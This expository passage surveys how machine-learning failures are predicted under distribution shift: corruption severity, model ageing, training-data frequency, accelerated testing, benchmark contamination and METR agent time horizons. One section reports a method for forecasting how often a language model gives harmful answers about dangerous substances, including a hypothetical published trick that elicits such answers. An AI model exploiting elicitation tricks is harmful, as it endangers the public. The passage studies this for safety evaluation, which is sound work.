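A researcher who adds noise to a photograph knows exactly how much was added. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark from 2019, applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet's test images at five levels of severity. Each level is a setting in the program that alters the images, such as the standard deviation of the noise, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur are not measured in the same unit.

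Studies often average the results over all five levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) examined what such averages hide. They added noise to images of handwritten digits at ten levels, raising its standard deviation in equal steps to 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness. From 20 models per method, they picked the three that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6.

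The table shows some of the results. Mixup, CAD and SD are three of the robustness methods. The last column, which is not from the paper, extends a straight line on the probit scale from levels 4 and 5 to level 6.

| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 6, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 69% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 51% |
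| Large network, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% | 52% |
| Large network, SD | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% | 80% |
| Large network, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% | 14% |

Accuracy at level 6 is hard to predict because accuracy at level 4 is a poor guide to it. Two of the large networks are equally accurate at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6, although the ordinarily trained models varied a lot among themselves at level 6. For the small network, CAD is slightly better than Mixup at level 4 and clearly worse at level 6. A steep fall in accuracy would not by itself prevent prediction, since fatigue life also falls steeply as stress rises.

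Two measured levels are more useful than one. The extrapolation is within four points of the measured accuracy in three rows but misses by 7 and 13 points in the other two. So artificial noise has something like a fatigue curve, but an engineer has to measure it for each network and can extrapolate it only a short way beyond the measured levels.

Li and colleagues used heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answers to find out why the curves differ. The ordinarily trained network relied on small local details, which work well on clean digits but disappear under noise. The CAD network relied more on overall shape. Accuracy collapses when the noise makes the local details useless, and Li and colleagues conclude that the level at which this happens depends on the task and the kind of shift.

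A severe shift isn't always a harder version of a mild one, so preparing a network for the severe shift doesn't always prepare it for the mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also coped with moderate noise. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, training on the largest rotations could make networks worse at small ones. Training on very dark, grainy versions of CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy even on the clean originals.

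The same severity level can also harm different networks by different amounts. On clean digits, classifiers built on CLIP performed as well as networks trained from scratch, but with one image network the gap between them grew by more than 40 points at the mildest noise level. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation, which is more common, hurt CLIP much less.

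For recent models that answer questions about images, a higher severity level does not reliably mean a larger loss of accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* reports that at least one step up in severity failed to increase the loss in 30% of cases on one set of questions and 56% on a harder one. This criterion is strict, since chance can reverse a step when a corruption has little effect. But the rank correlation between severity and loss was also only 0.71 on the first set and 0.34 on the harder one. The kind of corruption also mattered a great deal, since changes to an image's geometry or resolution caused 66% of the losses above 10 points on the first set and all of them on the harder one.

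*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found an effect that may contribute to this: stronger corruption did more damage to answers that had been right, but it also moved some wrong answers towards the right one. The paper interprets these improvements as instability, because a model that changes its answers more or less at random will sometimes correct a mistake. Accuracy measures only the net effect of both changes.

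Corruption levels work as a measure of severity when the network and the type of corruption stay the same. Natural shifts, such as a move to a new hospital or camera location, have no such levels, and robustness to synthetic shifts carries over poorly to them.

### Time since training

The age of a model is easy to know in advance. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, examined whether it predicts errors. They used 32 datasets: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times in outpatient clinics, 15 on flight delays at American airports and 11 on share prices. They chose records without abrupt changes and tested four types of model on each, one of them a neural network, which makes 128 combinations. They ran thousands of simulated deployments:

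1. Choose a random date and train a model on the year before it.
2. Measure the model's mean squared error at that time.
3. Choose a random number of days, and measure the error again on data from that much later.
4. Divide the later error by the earlier one, so that a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

The models degraded in 91% of the combinations, but the error curves had no common shape. Some errors grew gradually, and others hardly grew for a long time and then rose sharply. In other cases the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. Errors could rise and fall with the seasons, even in flight and clinic data that showed no obvious seasonal pattern. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years. Training the same network on three months of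 weather data instead of a year made the seasonal cycle in its errors stronger, with higher peaks.

When a model's parameters stay fixed, its error can grow only if the inputs or the right answers change. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. This goes too far if it means that the models themselves change. Their experiment does show that changes in the data can be too subtle to notice in a plot, and that models differ greatly in how they respond to them.

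For four types of model on two datasets, Vela and colleagues plotted the probability that a model's error is still below twice its original value after a given time. This curve is the closest thing to a failure law in the study, but its shape varied with both the type of model and the dataset. The study is also limited as evidence about neural networks, because only a quarter of the combinations of model and dataset involved one and all the tasks were to predict a number.

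Performance sometimes declines more smoothly. *Dyport*, a benchmark for programs that suggest new connections between biomedical concepts, tested models trained on data up to 2015 on each year from 2016 to 2022, and all of them got gradually worse. Elapsed time can work as a measure of severity when the world changes at a steady rate, but it can be badly misleading if that rate suddenly increases.

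### Rarity in the training data

CLIP's difficulty with noisy digits suggests a different measure, based on counting how often the training data contain what the network is tested on. If a network does badly on what it has seldom seen, these counts could predict where it will fail. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as goldfish, taken from 27 evaluation datasets. They looked for each concept in five collections of between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs, using word searches for the captions and an image-tagging program for the pictures. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both.

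For CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Suppose a model recognises concepts that have 1,000 training examples 40% of the time and those that have 10,000 examples 50% of the time. The trend predicts 60% for 100,000 examples and 70% for a million. Each further ten points requires ten times as many examples. The trend must eventually fail, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

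Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more near-copies of the test images for those concepts. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell sharply, but the logarithmic trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

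They then used the trend to predict that models would do poorly on rare concepts. To test this, they collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. This is stronger evidence than a fitted line, because they chose the concepts by frequency before testing the models. But they didn't predict how low accuracy would be for each concept. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons, since many people would struggle to tell a worm snake from other small brown snakes. Larger models narrowed the gap, gaining 1.58 points on the rare concepts for each extra point on ImageNet.

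Of the four measures, rarity comes closest to stress. A developer can count training examples before deployment, and the straight line appeared for every CLIP architecture and training collection that Udandarao and colleagues examined. A developer without access to the training data may still be able to estimate the counts from another web collection, because concept frequencies in different collections correlated at 0.63 to 0.97. A developer could also have used a count to anticipate CLIP's weak result on MNIST digits.

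The lines are straighter than the underlying data, however, because Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency, averaged the accuracy in each group, and left out groups with very few concepts. An average over hundreds of concepts can follow a line closely even when individual concepts lie far from it, and an engineer needs to know that scatter to set a safety margin.

Frequency also depends on what one counts. A network may have seen many cows and many beaches but few cows on beaches. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

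PMI = ln( p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

If "cow" and "beach" each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually occur together in only 0.001%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate, ln 0.1, or −2.3. On generated images of concept pairs, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with PMI in the training captions. Accuracy differed by 14% between the 5% of images with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found a similar relationship on real-world data.

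These results extend the measure to new combinations, but they also show how quickly counting becomes impractical. The 4,029 concepts form about 8 million pairs and 11 billion sets of three. Most of the larger combinations will never occur in a collection of 400 million images, so a count of zero doesn't show whether a new combination is harmless or dangerous. Captions also don't usually mention the scanner, the lighting or the camera angle.

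### Can harsher tests stand in for service?

With a good severity measure, engineers could test a network under severe conditions, where it fails often, and work out how often it would fail under ordinary ones. They do this routinely with machine parts. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week and about ten months at 112 loads a week. The acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14, so multiplying the life in the test by 14 gives the life in service, as long as the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace.

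*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) proposes similar tests for AI. Testers can run the software more often, give it corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs, or take it outside the conditions covered in training. The paper identifies the acceleration factor as the key step and says that it needs further modelling. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that anyone can supply it for image networks. Their argument has three premises:

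1. Harsher tests predict failures in service only if they provoke the same mechanism, and if testers understand how that mechanism responds to stress.
2. A network probably has many failure mechanisms that interact in complicated ways. When a test provokes several together, it is hard to relate stress to reliability.
3. Testers discover the mechanisms by testing, so they know only those that their tests happened to provoke. Tests on well-lit pictures of animals cannot reveal a weakness in the dark.

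They conclude that such tests cannot give strong evidence that a network is safe, because a curve can look convincing and still predict the wrong error rate. Suppose a network misreads 8% of X-rays at noise level 8, 4% at level 4 and 2% at level 2. The errors are proportional to the noise, so the network should misread 0.1% at the ordinary level of 0.1. But all the test images came from one scanner. In use, a tenth of the images come from another scanner, and the network misreads a fifth of those because it learned a shortcut that fails on them. These errors alone affect 2% of all images, which is twenty times the predicted rate, and testing at more noise levels would not have revealed them.

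The best reply to Goldman and Tsotsos is that engineers also fitted fatigue curves long before they understood the mechanism. Escobar and Meeker warn that a purely empirical model can fit the test data very well and still give nonsense when extrapolated, but they accept that extensive experience with a particular stress and failure mechanism can justify the extrapolation. Requiring a precise understanding of the mechanism is therefore too strict. The third premise also applies outside neural networks, since bridge engineers in the 1970s were surprised by cracks they had not thought to test for.

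Nobody yet has the records to support a failure law for neural networks like the fatigue curves engineers use for steel. Engineers trust those curves because they have compared them with many structures in service, made of much the same steel. For networks, someone would have to record failure rates in use and compare those rates with earlier tests at several severities of shift. New networks replace old ones every few months, often with different training data, so it is uncertain how much of the record would apply to the new ones. The accuracy lines give some hope because many architectures share them, but only under shifts that researchers have already measured.

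Harsh tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. Escobar and Meeker distinguish quantitative tests, which predict service life, from qualitative ones, which stress a product until it breaks so that engineers can fix the cause. They consider it very risky to predict performance in normal use from a qualitative test. The repairs can also be unnecessary, as when one manufacturer they cite spent heavily on removing a fault that would never have occurred in use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend accelerated tests mainly to see how a system degrades and whether its operators can detect and contain a failure. Goldman and Tsotsos' argument does little to undermine this use of the tests, which requires no extrapolation.

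### Average accuracy and rare failures

Most results on distribution shift concern networks that are wrong at least once in a hundred inputs, while safety standards concern much rarer failures. Goldman and Tsotsos cite targets of no more than one failure in 100 million driving hours for road vehicles and one in a billion flight hours for key aircraft components. On ImageNet, the best networks leave the right answer out of their top five guesses for about one image in a hundred. The gap is very large, even though not every such error would cause an accident, since another part of the car may catch it.

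A perfect score on an ordinary test set is not enough to show that a network fails on fewer than one in a million inputs. If a network fails on each independent input with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, this chance drops to 5% only after about 3 million inputs, so a tester needs about 3 million successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. With no failures on 10,000 images, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 300 in a million. A car's camera records 3 million frames in little more than a day, but these are not independent tests because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

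Average accuracy can favour the more dangerous network. Suppose network A has 99.0% accuracy and makes a dangerous mistake on one input in a million, while network B has 99.5% accuracy and makes a dangerous mistake on ten in a million. B scores higher on accuracy but makes dangerous mistakes ten times as often. On a test set of 10,000 images, neither network is likely to make a dangerous mistake, since the expected number is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B.

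Pan and colleagues treat average accuracy as a measure of capability, not of reliability. They approximate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and note that severity is often very uneven. If 99 of 100 failures each cause 1 unit of damage and the last causes 10,000, the average is about 101 units, and nearly all of it comes from one case that a small test would probably miss.

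A small error in the slope of an accuracy line causes a large error in the predicted rate of rare failures, even if the line stays straight far beyond the networks that researchers have tested. On the earlier line, with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.45, a network with one ID error in a million would make about 65 OOD errors in a million. If the true slope were 0.85, it would make about 165. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, the same difference in slope changes the predicted OOD accuracy by only two points, which is hard to notice in a plot.

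Test sets can also be biased because people usually collect images from convenient sources, so easy images may be more likely to be included than hard ones. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that if the correlation between an image's inclusion and the network's accuracy on it were about 0.1, a test set with half of all the images the network could ever be given would be no more informative than 100 images drawn at random. They chose 0.1 for illustration, and nobody knows the real value. Still, collecting more images in the same way does not remove the bias. Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception for cases such as a hospital that tests a network on every X-ray it took in a year, though the result would apply only to that hospital.

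Even an unbiased test set represents only one pattern of use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) stresses that reliability depends on the user as well as the software, so one network can have different failure rates for different customers. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes estimating the failure rate from evidence about a network's development and a record of failure-free operation. It assumes the worst case that fits the evidence, because ordinary Bayesian estimates from few or no failures can be dangerously optimistic.

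But the theorems they use assume independent inputs and a fixed pattern of use. Zhao and colleagues call changes in that pattern a major challenge for all arguments from field experience, and cite early work on handling them cautiously. Until such methods mature, a million trouble-free kilometres in one city are weak evidence about how often a car's network will fail in another.

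## Language models: when nobody knows what is new

Researchers can call a photograph in-distribution for an image network if they know which photographs the network learned from. A large language model learns to continue text by training on a collection that may contain trillions of words, and most developers don't disclose what their collections contain. Even a public collection can be too large to check. OLMo2, a family of open language models, was trained on public datasets, but *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* reports that searching those datasets for particular test questions was harder than expected.

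A question can also be absent from the training data but resemble many examples there. A freshly written algebra problem probably has thousands of similar problems in the training data, so a model may solve it because it was trained on those, just as CLIP did well on sketches because its training data included them.

Researchers therefore use substitutes for the unknown training distribution. Some fine-tune a model on a dataset of their choice and treat that dataset as in-distribution. Others write new questions to match an old benchmark, or use questions that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data.

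### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions were in the training data, so a model may be able to answer them from memory. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Repeated efforts to improve scores on a popular benchmark also favour methods that suit its particular questions, which has a similar effect even when the questions were not in the training data.

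*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including a typo in one. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the output contained the full question and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. In the table, HumanEval consists of programming problems and GSM8K of school arithmetic.

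| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The correction moves the Baidu model from first place to last. It probably overcorrects, because the model could have solved some of the leaked problems without having memorized them. It also misses questions that were in a model's training data but that the model doesn't reproduce.

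*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination directly by training a small model on six whole benchmarks, three times over. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% when it was trained only on other material. But the contaminated model still solved only 40% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

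Indirect signs of contamination are harder to interpret. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave models only the answer choices of medical questions and had them reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions and the weakest 9.3%, and models that reconstructed more also tended to answer more accurately. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could greater medical knowledge, which may help a model guess a question from its answer choices.

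### One model on several new datasets

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, by Boglioni and colleagues, tests language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "an animal is outdoors" follows from "a dog is running across a field". They fine-tuned three families of open models, OLMo2, OPT and SmolLM, on up to 128 examples from either SNLI, which contains sentences about pictures, or MNLI, which draws on ten kinds of written and spoken English. They used the chosen dataset as ID data, and the other dataset and six more as OOD data. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

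No model did well on every dataset. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs have nearly the same words in a different order. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS but only 60.7% on SciTail, a set of science questions on which the OPT model scored 76.8%.

Boglioni and colleagues then examined whether a good result on one OOD dataset goes together with a good result on another:

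1. Save the model at many points during fine-tuning, and measure its accuracy on the ID dataset and on each OOD dataset.
2. For each OOD dataset, fit a smooth curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the measured one. The remainder is the model's effective robustness at that point, with a curve in place of the usual line.
4. Calculate the correlation between the remainders for two OOD datasets.

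Removing the effect of ID accuracy in steps 2 and 3 can reverse the conclusion. Take a model with these accuracies at four points in its training:

| Point in training | ID dataset | OOD dataset A | OOD dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 | 80% | 72% | 78% |
| 4 | 90% | 86% | 84% |

The accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.92 because both rise as the model learns the task, but a test on A does not replace a test on B. The best straight-line prediction for both datasets is the ID accuracy minus 5 points. Whenever the model is above this prediction on A, it is below it on B by the same amount, so the differences from the prediction have a correlation of −1.

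In the experiments, these correlations followed no general trend. The table shows two pairs of OOD datasets for six of the eight models. RTE is a general test of inference, while ANLI and PAWS were designed to defeat simple rules of thumb.

| Model | SciTail and RTE, fine-tuned on MNLI | ANLI and PAWS, fine-tuned on MNLI | ANLI and PAWS, fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.24 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
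| OPT 30B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.93 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.74 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The correlation between SciTail and RTE changed sign within the OLMo2 family. The correlation between ANLI and PAWS was positive for all eight models after fine-tuning on MNLI, but close to zero for six of them after fine-tuning on SNLI.

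Some of this variation is probably noise. The OPT models never did much better than guessing on PAWS, and small deviations from guessing carry little information. The fitted curves also explained only about 62% of the variation in OOD accuracy on average, and the correlations tended to be higher where the curves fitted better. Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task and followed one model at a time, so their results don't show whether models robust on one dataset tend to be robust on others. But they show that a developer who uses one OOD dataset to decide when to stop fine-tuning may pick a version that does worse on another.

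### Rebuilt tests of arithmetic and programming

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks, every model lost accuracy. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new version of GSM8K, which OpenAI had published in 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, which take about as many steps to solve as the old ones and have answers of similar size.

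Two checks suggest that the new problems closely match the old ones. Annotators who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With a 15-minute limit, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost almost no accuracy. The losses were concentrated in certain model families, such as Phi and Mistral. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.6. These uneven losses point to contamination, since a small unintended shift like the one in the rebuilt image tests should have lowered every model's accuracy.

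Even the models with large losses did not rely on memory alone. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that its developers kept the old problems out of the training data for this model only. They suggest that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers.

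The most recent comparable test concerns models that edit and run code on their own. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of them, for instance by requiring lower-case file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks with two current models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

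Unlike GSM1k, which consists of new tasks, MaxxBench alters old ones, so it measures whether a model can depart from a familiar solution. The altered tasks may also be inherently harder than the originals. With only 89 tasks, chance can move each score by several points, so the difference between the two drops means little. There is separate evidence of a leak for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An automatic judge found that the model's output on 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, contained grading rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi K3 produced such rules on one task.

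Newly published contest problems save researchers the work of building a matching set. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared 90 models' results on the AIME of February 2025 with their results on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. They fitted

logit(AIME accuracy) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 accuracy) + γ

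where γ applies only to models released after the contest. This is an accuracy line with an extra term for contamination. If the later models had learned the AIME answers, they would do better on the contest than their MATH-500 results predict, and γ would be positive. The estimate was positive, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A modest effect therefore remains possible. The test also covers only one sense of "new", because the 2025 problems resemble those of earlier years and can't show how a model copes with an unfamiliar kind of problem.

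### Attainable scores from training compute

The main subject of that paper is the relation between benchmark scores and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the base model. Models with equal compute can have very different scores, because developers adapt the same base model in many ways. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore estimate an attainable score, the level that 98% of models with a given compute don't exceed. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

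attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))), where z = log₁₀(compute)

The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it. Raising the curve slightly therefore reduces the penalty for each model above it by 49 times as much as it increases the penalty for each model below it, so the total penalty is lowest when 2% of the models lie above the curve. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the attainable scores are 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge) and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

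To check whether the curves stay valid, the team divided several thousand models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curves to one period and tested them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

The two-point gap concerns the share of models on or below the curves, not how closely the curves predict scores. A horizontal line at a score of 100% would have every model on or below it, so it would also miss the intended 98% by only two points. The penalty is a better test because it depends on how far the models are from the curve. On later models, the S-shaped curves had an average penalty about 21% lower than horizontal lines fitted to the same earlier models, so knowing the compute helps, but only moderately.

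Each of these tests covered only the next period, usually three months, and stayed within the range of compute in the earlier data. In a longer test on about 2,400 other models, some from as late as March 2026, the old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was mathematics, where the estimated attainable score on the hard problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, perhaps partly because newer models of the same size train on more text and so use more compute.

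A company can use such a curve to plan a training budget. The curve gives an upper limit for well-adapted models on a fixed benchmark, so a user can't predict from it how often a particular model will fail in a new setting.

### Success on one task and on the next

A user who has no labelled data for a task might first test a language model on related tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this indicates the model's performance on the new task. The researchers took 31 tables on subjects such as patients, bank customers and flights, and turned the rows into text. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, predicted one column from the others without any labelled examples. Varying the predicted column gave 316 tasks.

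How well a language model predicted one column of a table was a poor guide to how well it predicted another column of the same table. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between tables accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC. Part of the reason is that some outcomes are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, differences between tables accounted for 53% of the variation. Language models thus seem to be better at some subjects than others, but a user who needs accurate predictions can't rely on the subject alone. Different language models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an R² of about 0.5 between GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model.

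The best label-free predictor of a model's performance was the spread of its predictions. A model that gives every patient a risk of about 30% doesn't distinguish between them. The standard deviation of the predicted probabilities explained 60% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o, but only 27% for the Llama model. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5) had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. There were clear exceptions, and a model that confidently follows a shortcut would also produce widely spread predictions. Ren and colleagues recommend using the measure to screen out unpromising tasks, then testing on labelled data before any important use. The models they studied are now several generations old.

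### Forecasting rare failures

A tester who only counts failures needs millions of trials to show that they are very rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer trials by measuring probabilities instead. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities, even if that answer never appears during the test.

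The forecast works as follows:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of all the queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

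The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume it approaches the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight.

The line implies that ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

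Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They compared it with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten.

| Forecast | Error, line through the highest scores | Error, bell curve |
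|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some very large misses must account for much of the average error. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, because a developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model.

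The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they haven't tested it there.

The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ. Suppose that after the test, somebody publishes a trick that produces a harmful answer one time in ten, and one query in 10,000 uses it. A million queries would then include 100 with the trick and produce about ten harmful answers, even if the forecast had been close to zero. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to a model and users may put it to new uses as its abilities grow. They suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the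 forecast during deployment.

In the comparison with metal fatigue, the number of queries corresponds to the number of load cycles, not the stress. The method estimates how the risk grows when the same kind of load repeats more often, but it can't predict the effect of a heavier load. Jones and colleagues report the size of the errors in these estimates.

### How quickly a regularity can expire

Changes in the models can also end a regularity. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 the best verified score was 3.0%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The later figure is the company's own, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a gap of 92 points.

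In May 2025, every verified score supported the conclusion that language models fail on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Sixteen months later, that conclusion was useless for predicting how the newest model would perform. A line fitted to the early accuracy scores would hardly have helped, because a handful of right answers would have determined its slope.

The two scores don't show what caused the change. Newer models may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. An engineer who wants to use a newer model on a different kind of new problem needs to know which explanation is right, because only the first gives a reason to expect the model to succeed.

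## Agents in conditions that were not tested

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, for example by editing files, running programs and reading the results. It can make a mistake at any step, and may then recover, fail the task, or do damage that lasts after the task ends. When researchers plot an agent's success rate against task length, the curve looks much like the survival curve of a machine part.

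### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, summarises this curve with a single number. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. The agent itself is usually several times faster when it succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

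1. Contractors with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%.

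The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

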